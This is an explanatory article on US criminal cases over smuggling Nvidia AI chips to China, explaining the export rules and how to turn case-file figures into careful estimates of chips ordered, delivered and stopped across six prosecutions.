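# What US Prosecutions for AI Chip Smuggling Show About How Many Chips Reach China

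## The export rules, the charges and the figures a case file contains

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Nearly all the GPUs at issue come from the American company Nvidia. Since 2025 the US Justice Department has brought a series of criminal cases against people and companies it accuses of sending such chips to China without permission, or trying to. Nobody publishes statistics on smuggling, and smugglers do not declare their goods honestly, so the documents from these cases are among the few public sources of figures on particular shipments.

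Prosecutors did not write the case files to measure how many chips reach China. To get a quantity from one, a reader has to work out whether the law barred the shipment on the day it left, what the defendant is accused of, who vouches for the number, and what the number counts.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It first restricted advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS released a second rule on 25 October 2023, which took effect that November and added more Nvidia models, including ones the company had developed for China after the first rule. An exporter needs a BIS licence to send a covered chip to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

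BIS agents quote the thresholds in the affidavits (sworn statements) they file at the start of a case. In *Criminal Complaint*, filed against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company, Fox (2025) writes that the controls cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4800 or more, or as low as 1600 if its "performance density" is 5.92 or more.

Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a score of about 15,800. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its score is the same. Performance density is the score divided by the area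 of the chip in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips, each scoring under 4,800.

Fox lists the H100, the H200 and boards of eight A100s under one export classification number, the single A100 under another, and certain servers with A100 boards under a third. All three carried the same licence requirement for China, so exporters could not avoid it by mounting the chips in a larger machine.

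Whether an export needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. But a shipment to an ordinary customer in Taiwan or Thailand needed none, Fox writes. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said the same of Malaysia and Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). So many of these cases involve false destinations because naming a Malaysian customer on the papers, for example, made an unlawful export look lawful. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement, but the bureau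 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

### How the rules have moved

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that on the same day the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and the company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in Texas over a scheme that included H200s.

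The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rule on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is not. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the goods before they leave. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports to China from a third country, so the change does not help someone who buys H200s for Malaysia and sends them on to China.

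Legal deliveries took months to arrive. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Since then, an H200 in a Chinese data centre has not by itself been evidence of smuggling unless it was already there in 2025.

The legal trade has since stalled. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts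 China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, added that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast. H200s may still go to China under licence, but Nvidia has no current plans to send any.

Congress may tighten the rules again. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of stricter chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, which is not yet law, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

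The gap for third countries has narrowed too. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described as a further restriction on China's access to the best chips. It took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre, anywhere, that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Chips in a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers do not belong in a count of chips that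 have entered China, though they may be a policy problem.

For an H200, the position by date of export is this:

| Date of export | To a buyer in China or Hong Kong | To a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 to 14 January 2026 | Licence required; BIS presumes denial | No licence in practice |
| 15 January to 18 November 2026 | Licence required; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | No licence in practice |
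| From 19 November 2026 | Licence required; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | Licence required, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the US |

Prosecutors apply the export rules in force on the day the chip left. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that they still have to enforce "the laws as they existed", whatever the White House later decides. An H200 that went to Shenzhen without a licence in March 2025 remains a smuggled chip, even if the same buyer could have obtained one legally in September 2026. Likewise, a genuine sale to a Malaysian firm in 2024 does not become smuggling because the same sale would need a licence today.

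Any tally should therefore keep the export date beside each number. The date will matter more in future cases, because an unlicensed sale to a Malaysian buyer can now be an offence without proof that the chips were going on to China. Some future case totals may therefore include chips that were never bound for China.

### What prosecutors charge

Prosecutors repeatedly charge three offences. The first is violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorises the licence rules. The second is smuggling, under section 554 of title 18 of the US Code. It applies earlier in the supply chain, to anyone who buys, hides, sells or helps to move goods before export, knowing that they are to leave the country illegally. The third is giving false export information, under section 305 of title 13. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth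 $2,500 or more or needs a licence.

The third offence can make chips harder to count. Fox alleges that the network around Yuan declared its GPUs as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". If so, customs statistics cannot be used to check the case files, because the chips are recorded as other goods.

None of these charges requires that a chip reach China. ECRA treats attempts and conspiracies the same as completed exports, and section 554 covers attempts. Yuan's charge is conspiracy under ECRA. A companion filing, *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), accuses Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, of conspiracy and smuggling, alleging that Gong hired people to put false labels on Nvidia goods in New Jersey warehouses. Agents detained some of those goods before they could leave. A court could convict on such facts even if no chips were delivered.

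The totals in case files often combine completed and attempted exports. According to CyberScoop, court documents in the Texas case describe a scheme to "export, or attempt to export, more than 7,000" H100s and H200s. That total helps describe the crime, but it doesn't show how many chips arrived.

### Who vouches for the number

From weakest to strongest, the documents run: press release, complaint affidavit, indictment, plea agreement, verdict.

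A press release is the prosecutors' unsworn summary. An affidavit is better evidence because a named agent swears to it and usually explains where a figure comes from, such as shipping records or an interview with a warehouse manager. But the standard of proof is low. Fox and O'Neill both state that they mean to show only "probable cause", or reasonable grounds for the charge, and that they have not included everything they know. Their figures are therefore unproved and may be incomplete.

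An indictment is a set of allegations approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecution's evidence and decide whether it justifies a trial. People other than the investigators have therefore reviewed the case, but the standard is still probable cause.

In a plea agreement, the defendant admits to facts, normally against their own interest. But the text is negotiated, and a defendant facing up to ten years for smuggling has reasons to accept one figure and resist another. The admission also binds only the person who makes it. In the case over servers from Super Micro Computer, EconoTimes reports that the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large. Whatever Sun has admitted about the servers is still an allegation against Liaw.

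A guilty verdict ranks highest as evidence, since the prosecution has had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt against a defence that could contest it. But this ranking can mislead on quantities, because the jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, and the offences do not depend on the number of chips. A verdict may leave the total in the indictment as uncertain as before, in which case a plea agreement that states a number is the better source. A failed prosecution does not show that no chips were shipped. In one of the five cases that EconoTimes reviews, a judge excluded key evidence, which can defeat a charge for reasons unrelated to what was shipped.

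The terms for goods that officials have stopped also differ in strength. Detention is a temporary hold while officials check whether a shipment may lawfully leave, and the owner can still get the goods back. After BIS detained the New Jersey GPUs in May 2025, Fox alleges, Yuan and others made up a story to get them released. In a seizure, the government takes goods because it believes they are evidence or part of an offence. CyberScoop describes a seizure in Atlanta in February 2025, when BIS investigators took a shipment of GPU boards with incorrect shipping information. Forfeiture legally transfers ownership to the government and can apply to money as well as goods. One batch of chips may go through all three steps and appear in three documents months apart, so a count should include it only once, and drop it if officials release the goods.

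### What the number counts

Case files may count chips, baseboards (circuit boards that join up to eight GPUs) or servers (complete computers built around such a board). An indictment in Taiwan alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China, according to EconoTimes. If each server held eight GPUs, that would be 592 of 1,040 chips. This conversion is reliable only when the file identifies the model, and the server count itself can also be unreliable. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China.

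Some figures are in cruder units, such as pallets. O'Neill writes of 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way, but the number of chips can't be worked out without a packing list.

Dollar values are the most common substitute for a chip count and the least reliable, because the reader has to supply a price per chip. At an assumed $25,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to 96,000 H200s, about a sixth of the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold most of those 600,000 in other quarters, or one of the figures may be wrong, and the dollar total isn't enough to tell which. In a smuggling case, the price may also include a middleman's markup or the rest of the server.

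A count of chips also doesn't show differences between models. To add A100s to H200s, analysts convert both into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. One simple method is to multiply the number of each chip by its total processing performance and divide by that of the H100. By this measure, an A100 is worth 4,992 / 15,800, or about 0.32 H100s, and an H200 is worth 1. A shipment of 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H200s is therefore about 1,320 H100-equivalents. The method ignores memory, so it understates the H200's performance on work limited by memory.

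Even with the units settled, a single scheme produces three different quantities. Suppose a case file supports the following:

- Ordered: the scheme agreed to buy 1,000 GPUs.
- Delivered: shipping records trace 400 of them to Hong Kong.
- Stopped: agents detained 250 in a US warehouse.

That leaves 350 chips unexplained. The sellers may never have supplied them, or the chips may have reached China undetected. The file supports a lower bound of 400 on the chips that reached China or Hong Kong, so the true number cannot be smaller if the facts behind it are correct. Neither the 1,000 nor the 750 left after subtracting the detained chips is a lower bound on deliveries. The 750 is the most that this order can have delivered.

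If the 400 comes from an affidavit, the lower bound holds only if the allegation is true. It also depends on the wording. "At least 400" can support a lower bound, but "approximately 400" might mean 380, and "up to 400" sets a ceiling. One case file can give a minimum for smuggling as a whole, but not a maximum. If 400 chips got through in this scheme, then at least 400 got through in all, but how many more depends on the detection rate (the share of smuggled chips that ever appears in a public case), which nobody knows.

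## How to count the chips in one case: Texas and California

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, as did Hsu's company, Hao Global. Prosecutors announced the pleas that December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export at least $160 million" worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

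The $160 million is the value of what Hsu agreed to buy. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* lists 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, for a total of $160,815,000. That makes 7,032 chips at an average of about $22,900 each. Both counts divide evenly by eight (484 boards of H100s and 395 of H200s), as expected if Hsu was ordering full baseboards.

### What Hsu bought and paid for

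Several smaller sums appear in accounts of the same case, and four of them are close to $50 million. They measure different things.

| Sum | What it measures | Chips at $22,900 each |
|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Orders Hsu agreed to | 7,032 |
| At least $60 million | GPUs Hao Global bought from its supplier | About 2,600 |
| $53 million | What Hsu paid | About 2,300 |
| About $50 million | Chips that investigators say reached China | About 2,200 |
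| More than $50 million | Money Hao Global received from China | Not a count of chips |
| More than $50 million | Chips and cash the government seized | Not a count of chips |

The $60 million figure comes from Fox, and the $53 million figure from Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Both can be right if Hsu took about $60 million of goods and still owed some of the bill. Agents stopped roughly $6 million of the goods in Atlanta. That leaves $47 million to $54 million to go on to China, which is consistent with the investigators' "about $50 million".

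The same assumption explains another figure. Click2Houston reports that the authorities prevented about $100 million of further exports, which is almost exactly the difference between the $160.8 million of orders and the $60 million of purchases. If the figure was calculated this way, most of the "prevented" exports were chips that Hsu never had.

This reconciliation is only an inference. Investigators may instead have taken the $50 million that arrived from China as the value of the chips sent there. In that case, 2,200 is the number of chips the Chinese buyers paid for, and some of those may never have reached them.

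### The price per chip

The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed two of the orders from court documents and identified the supplier as Lenovo, the computer maker. It found no indication in those documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says Hsu falsified identity and compliance papers.

In October 2024 Hao Global ordered 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. That is $180,000 a board, or $22,500 a chip if each board held eight. The next order, in January 2025, was for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. If the H100s again cost $22,500 each, the H200s cost $37.6 million in total, or $23,500 each.

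At these two prices, the whole scheme's 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s would cost $161.4 million, within 0.4% of the actual $160.8 million. This match makes it very likely that the October boards were full, and therefore that the October order was for 480 chips.

The $22,900 price has limited use outside this case. Lenovo charged it to a customer the company believed to be legitimate, for boards without the rest of the server, so dividing a smuggler's resale total by that price would normally overcount the chips. Older models are also far cheaper. BIS valued 85 A100s it detained in June 2025 at $663,000, or $7,800 each.

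### Following the shipments

The delivery of the October order is the best documented. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the goods and sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The goods left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. The buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

Chips can count as "ordered" when little has been paid for them. For the January order, a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. The deposit was under 3% of the price, but the total includes all 2,400 chips in the order.

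Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards, or 256 chips. BIS agents detained these boards in Atlanta on 24 February. The Wire China writes that the order "never made it", which suggests that none of the 2,400 chips arrived, but it reports what happened to only these 32 boards.

If none did, the investigators' $50 million must include about $39 million of chips from other orders. The orders other than those from October and January total 4,152 chips, worth $94.4 million, and about 1,700 of these would have had to get through. Fox gives some support for this, writing that Hao Global scheduled another pickup at the supplier's distribution centre on 14 March and that the goods reached a New York warehouse the next day. Fox also writes that shipping records trace Hsu's purchases to China through Singapore and Malaysia, but gives no chip count.

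The affidavits against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong describe two more possible deliveries. Both men had pleaded not guilty as of early 2026 and faced a jury trial in Houston, so the details are allegations.

Agents found a bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for goods) from mid-March 2025 for three pallets sent to the Hong Kong logistics company. The pallets held 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Sandkyan was the invented brand on the false labels, and Fox writes that agents believe the pieces were Nvidia GPUs. The shipment held 184 chips if each piece was a full baseboard, or 23 if each was a single GPU.

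The other possible delivery is larger. On 29 April Gong told a group chat of relabelling workers to expect 60 units, and that evening a member reported finishing all 60. O'Neill reads "units" as baseboards, which would mean 480 chips. The logistics company running the warehouse sent all of this customer's goods to one New York shipping company, which was then declaring exports of "adapters" to Canada. The 60 units probably left the country, but O'Neill does not trace them across the border.

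It is also unclear who bought either batch. Hsu's goods were moving through the same warehouses in the same months, so the investigators' $50 million may already include these chips, and adding them could count them twice.

### The New Jersey warehouse

The affidavit against Yuan describes two detentions of the same equipment. Agents first removed the equipment, worth more than $30 million, from a New Jersey warehouse on 13 May 2025. The people waiting for it thought an undercover agent had stolen it, and they agreed to pay $1 million to get it back. Yuan allegedly organised a team to inspect it first. After the money arrived, BIS openly detained the equipment on 28 May.

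Fox lists what BIS detained, and also quotes the inventory that the inspectors carried. The lists use different words, but their quantities match line by line:

| BIS list | Inspectors' inventory | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 91 H200 eight-GPU baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards | 728 |
| 20 A100 eight-GPU baseboards | Part of 43 A100 modules | 160 |
| 23 unidentified baseboards | The other 23 A100 modules | 184 if full |
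| 31 servers, listed as A100 models | 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 248 if each held eight |
| 14 boxes of 10 H200s | 14 cards | 140 |

Altered labels kept BIS from identifying 23 of the baseboards. The inventory suggests they were A100s, because these 23 and the 20 identified A100 baseboards add up to the 43 on the inspectors' list. But anyone using only the inventory would have counted "14 cards" as 14 chips, when BIS found 14 boxes of ten cards each.

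The number of loose H200s is still uncertain. A planning document that one of Yuan's alleged co-conspirators circulated in June refers to 100 H200 cards, and an invoice from one of the pallets was also for 100.

The count is firm for the 888 chips on boards that BIS identified as eight-GPU models. Assuming everything else was at full capacity, the total is 1,460 chips (868 H200s and 592 A100s), or about 1,055 H100-equivalents. Dividing BIS's valuation of $30.3 million by the Texas price would have given about 1,320 chips, without revealing that two-fifths of the chips were A100s, a much weaker model.

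At least some of these goods, and perhaps all of them, did not come from Hsu. Hsu's orders included no A100s. Two bills of lading from the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, the invoice for 100 H200s listed an Australian buyer, and the planning document listed the 100 cards under "another owner". The 91 H200 baseboards could have been Hsu's, but Fox does not connect them to Hao Global. So the New Jersey chips cannot simply be subtracted from the 7,032.

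The 85 A100s came from the same Massachusetts retailer. They passed through the Virginia office of Yuan's company before BIS stopped them on their way to Taiwan.

### Ordered, delivered and stopped

The cautious reading of "delivered" below includes only chips documented as having travelled to Hong Kong. The generous reading uses the investigators' $50 million figure and assumes that the relabelled goods were full baseboards that reached China.

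| Goods | Ordered | Delivered, cautious | Delivered, generous | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, October 2024 order | 480 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| Hao Global, January 2025 order | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Hao Global, all other orders | 4,152 | 0 | About 1,700 | None identified |
| **Hao Global total** | **7,032** | **480** | **About 2,200** | **256** |
| 23 "adapter" pieces, March 2025 | Unknown | 0 | 184 | 0 |
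| 60 relabelled units, April 2025 | Unknown | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| New Jersey warehouse, May 2025 | Unknown | 0 | 0 | 888 to 1,460 |
| A100s from Virginia, June 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The lower bound for the Texas case is therefore 480 chips. The best estimate for Hao Global is about 2,200, though "about $50 million" could mean $45 million to $55 million, which gives a range of roughly 2,000 to 2,400 chips. If the March and April batches came entirely from other sellers, the high estimate for the whole network rises to nearly 2,900.

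Even on the generous reading, at least 4,000 of the chips Hsu ordered are not counted as either delivered or stopped. Lenovo probably never supplied most of them, since Hsu had paid for only a third of the order by value and Lenovo had little reason to deliver $100 million of hardware on credit.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and may provide more detail. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026, and the smuggling charge carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

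The government's seizure total does not establish the number of chips either. The U.S. Department of Justice described the seizures as more than $50 million "in advanced GPUs" in the subheading of its announcement, but as "Nvidia technologies and cash" in the text below. The goods stopped in Atlanta, New Jersey and Virginia were worth about $37 million together, and the payment for the New Jersey goods adds $1 million. At least $12 million must be other cash, or goods that neither affidavit describes, so it would be a mistake to convert the whole $50 million into 2,200 seized chips.

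### How press reports changed the quantity

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hao Global "smuggled about $160 million worth" of GPUs and that the authorities had seized around $50 million of chips from the company. But the $160 million includes attempted smuggling, and the $50 million includes cash and other people's goods. The public radio station KEDT (2025) also described the full $160 million as smuggled. CyberScoop quoted the "attempt" wording from court documents, but wrote elsewhere in the article that the company had sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses.

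Without the word "attempted", all 7,032 chips ordered would be counted as delivered. That is more than three times the investigators' estimate and nearly fifteen times the documented minimum.

Errors can also make the count too low. Covering Katy News reported that agents stopped "32 chips" in Atlanta, but the shipment was 32 baseboards, each holding eight chips, so the article understated it by a factor of eight. It also reported that law enforcement stopped the $160 million in exports that Hsu attempted, right after reporting that $50 million of chips had reached China.

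A reader without the court papers can catch some of this by checking the price. Thirty-two H100s would cost about $730,000, which is oddly little for the first of three parts of a $55.6 million order.

### California: 21 shipments and no chip total

Prosecutors have not announced how many chips were involved in the case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, near Los Angeles, though they describe a long run of shipments. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that the pair exported "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025.

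Its evidence concerns routes and payments. Records show a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors say those companies never paid ALX. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of diversion, but the number of shipments doesn't establish the number of chips, because shipments can vary widely in size.

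The Texas figures at least show that ALX's 21 shipments were not all as large as Hsu's first. If they had been, ALX would have moved about 10,000 chips, worth some $230 million. "Tens of millions" means less than $100 million, so the average shipment was worth under $4.8 million, less than half as much as Hsu's.

The largest known invoice allows a rough estimate of the number of chips. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* reports that ALX allegedly gave false customer information to suppliers including Super Micro Computer, and that a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million named a customer in Singapore. US officers found no such company at the address. At the Texas price, the invoice would cover about 1,240 H100s. If it was for complete servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would cover about 760 H100s.

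Neither figure belongs in the "delivered" column, because an invoice shows only a sale to ALX, and the court papers state only that ALX "appears" to have shipped the products to different end users.

The uncertain mix of models also makes the chips harder to count. The department quotes a description of one product as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market", which fits the H100, but it describes the December 2024 shipment only as GPUs that needed a licence for China. Since November 2023 that category has also included the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a launch price of $1,599. For $1 million, a buyer could get about 44 H100s at the Texas price, or more than 600 RTX 4090s at the launch price.

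So the department's account supports a minimum dollar value but not a minimum number of H100s. If the allegation is true, at least $20 million of controlled chips went to China. At the Texas price, that would be about 870 H100s if the shipments contained nothing else, and fewer if they included gaming cards or if the value covers whole servers. The phrase "Millions of Nvidia Chips" in Technology Magazine's headline would imply at least $46 billion of hardware at the same price.

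Geng and Yang did not enter pleas at their first court appearance in August 2025, and the court scheduled their arraignment for 11 September. Agents had already searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones, which prosecutors say held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Counting the chips would require the models and quantities in each shipment, from either those messages or the suppliers' sales records.

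## How to add the cases together

Four more federal cases belong in the tally with the Texas and California cases. The Florida case has a chip count, while the cases over Super Micro Computer and EarthMade Computer are described mostly in dollars. In the fourth case, a scheme to buy servers through Thailand, no chips moved. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, the prosecutors' accounts of these cases are allegations.

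### Florida: 400 chips and $3.89 million

Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen allegedly exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), law enforcement then disrupted two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The supercomputers held 80 H100s if each had eight. The government is also seeking forfeiture of those 50 H200s, which count only once.

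The defendants allegedly received the $3.89 million from China, but the goods may have been worth a different amount. BIS valued the A100s from Virginia at $7,800 each, and at that price 400 would be worth about $3.1 million. The rest of the money could be a markup or a down payment on the later orders. The case includes a chip count, so we don't need to estimate one from the money. The 400 A100s equal about 126 H100s in computing power.

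### Super Micro: $2.5 billion sold, $510 million traced

The largest case is against Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the company's link to the case. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives a value for the servers diverted to China only between late April and mid-May 2025, at least about $510 million.

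If the allegations are true, the full amount diverted is probably more than $510 million, because the department also describes "massive quantities" of servers going to China over the whole scheme. But it doesn't say how much of the other $2 billion was diverted. The $510 million also covers only servers assembled in the United States, while the $2.5 billion includes some assembled elsewhere.

Reports differ on when Sun pleaded guilty. The court docket is the better source for the plea date, and it gives 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes refers to a "Nov. 12 plea agreement", but *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was already part of a deal in October. The agreement may have been filed or made public on 12 November.

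China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists Sun's four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment included only the first three. EconoTimes reports that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and will be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

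None of these reports gives a number of servers or a dollar value that Sun admitted, so the plea confirms that Sun took part in a smuggling conspiracy but doesn't confirm the $510 million figure. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April and is due in court on 3 May 2027.

### Zheng, Kelly and English: large orders, no deliveries

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers for China in the name of Thai companies. Several dollar figures describe the same attempt. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, for about $170 million. English paid just over $20 million of that amount in January 2024.

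The "nearly $62 million" in some reports comes from a purchase order dated 29 December 2023. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* gives the order's value as $61,788,560, for 232 servers. These were probably part of the 750, so adding the order to the $170 million would count them twice.

The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money after the chip supplier could not verify the Thai buyer. English tried again in April 2024. The department says this order was for 500 servers, or 4,000 chips if each server held eight, while CRN says it was for 500 H100s. That deal failed too. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

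### Greg Lui: more than $300 million in servers

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly sent servers containing controlled GPUs to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. That money was probably payment for some of the servers already counted in the $300 million, so the two figures should not be added together.

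Kovar describes one transaction in detail. Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur from Los Angeles. They had then gone to a China-based buyer, according to what a co-conspirator later told an official in Malaysia. If each server held eight chips, the shipment contained 216. The evidence for the other deliveries comes from the prosecutors' total.

### The six cases side by side

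The table shows each case as of December 2026. Lui's case was still the newest federal one on 29 November, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). The Texas row includes the goods stopped in New Jersey and Virginia, some of which came from other sellers.

| Case | Status | Period | Ordered or sold | Allegedly delivered | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
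| Texas (Hao Global) | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty | Oct 2024 to June 2025 | 7,032 GPUs from Hao Global | About 2,200 GPUs, 480 of them documented | 1,229 to 1,801 GPUs |
| California (ALX) | Charged Aug 2025; later status unknown | Oct 2022 to July 2025 | At least $28.4 million; GPUs unknown | At least $20 million; GPUs unknown | Unknown |
| Florida (Ho and others) | Charged Nov 2025; later status unknown | Sept 2023 to Nov 2025 | 450 GPUs and ten H100 systems | 400 GPUs | 50 GPUs and ten H100 systems |
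| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large | 2024 to 2025 | About $2.5 billion; GPUs unknown | At least $510 million; GPUs unknown | Unknown |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Charged March 2026; later status unknown | May 2023 to April 2024 | 600 controlled servers, then 500 more sought | 0 | 0 |
| Lui (EarthMade) | Charged Sept 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million; GPUs unknown | More than $300 million; GPUs unknown | Unknown |

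The zero under "stopped" for Zheng, Kelly and English is deliberate. The companies refused the sale, so authorities had nothing to detain.

### What the $974 million adds together

Dennis writes that prosecutors have named "roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers" in four cases. That total combines $510 million from the Super Micro case, $300 million from the Lui case, $160 million from the Texas case and $3.89 million from the Florida case.

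These amounts measure different things. Those for Super Micro and Lui are alleged deliveries, the Texas amount includes chips that Hsu never received, and the Florida amount is money rather than goods. Dennis acknowledges in a note to the chart that the figures measure slightly different things, but the article still describes the total as diverted goods. It also leaves out ALX and the $170 million Thai order.

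The same cases support three separate tallies:

| Case | Press total | Everything alleged | Alleged deliveries | Deliveries admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million | $2.5 billion | $510 million | Unknown |
| Lui | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | None |
| Texas | $160 million | $161 million | About $50 million | At least $10.8 million |
| Florida | $3.9 million | About $7 million | About $3 million | Unknown |
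| Zheng, Kelly and English | Left out | $170 million, plus 500 servers | 0 | 0 |
| ALX | Left out | At least $28 million | At least $20 million | Unknown |
| **Total** | **$974 million** | **About $3.2 billion** | **About $880 million** | **At least $10.8 million** |

The Florida values are estimates based on chip prices in the other cases. The $3.2 billion includes every server sold to the Southeast Asian buyer, whether or not prosecutors say it reached China. It also includes some servers in the Thai order that had no controlled chip.

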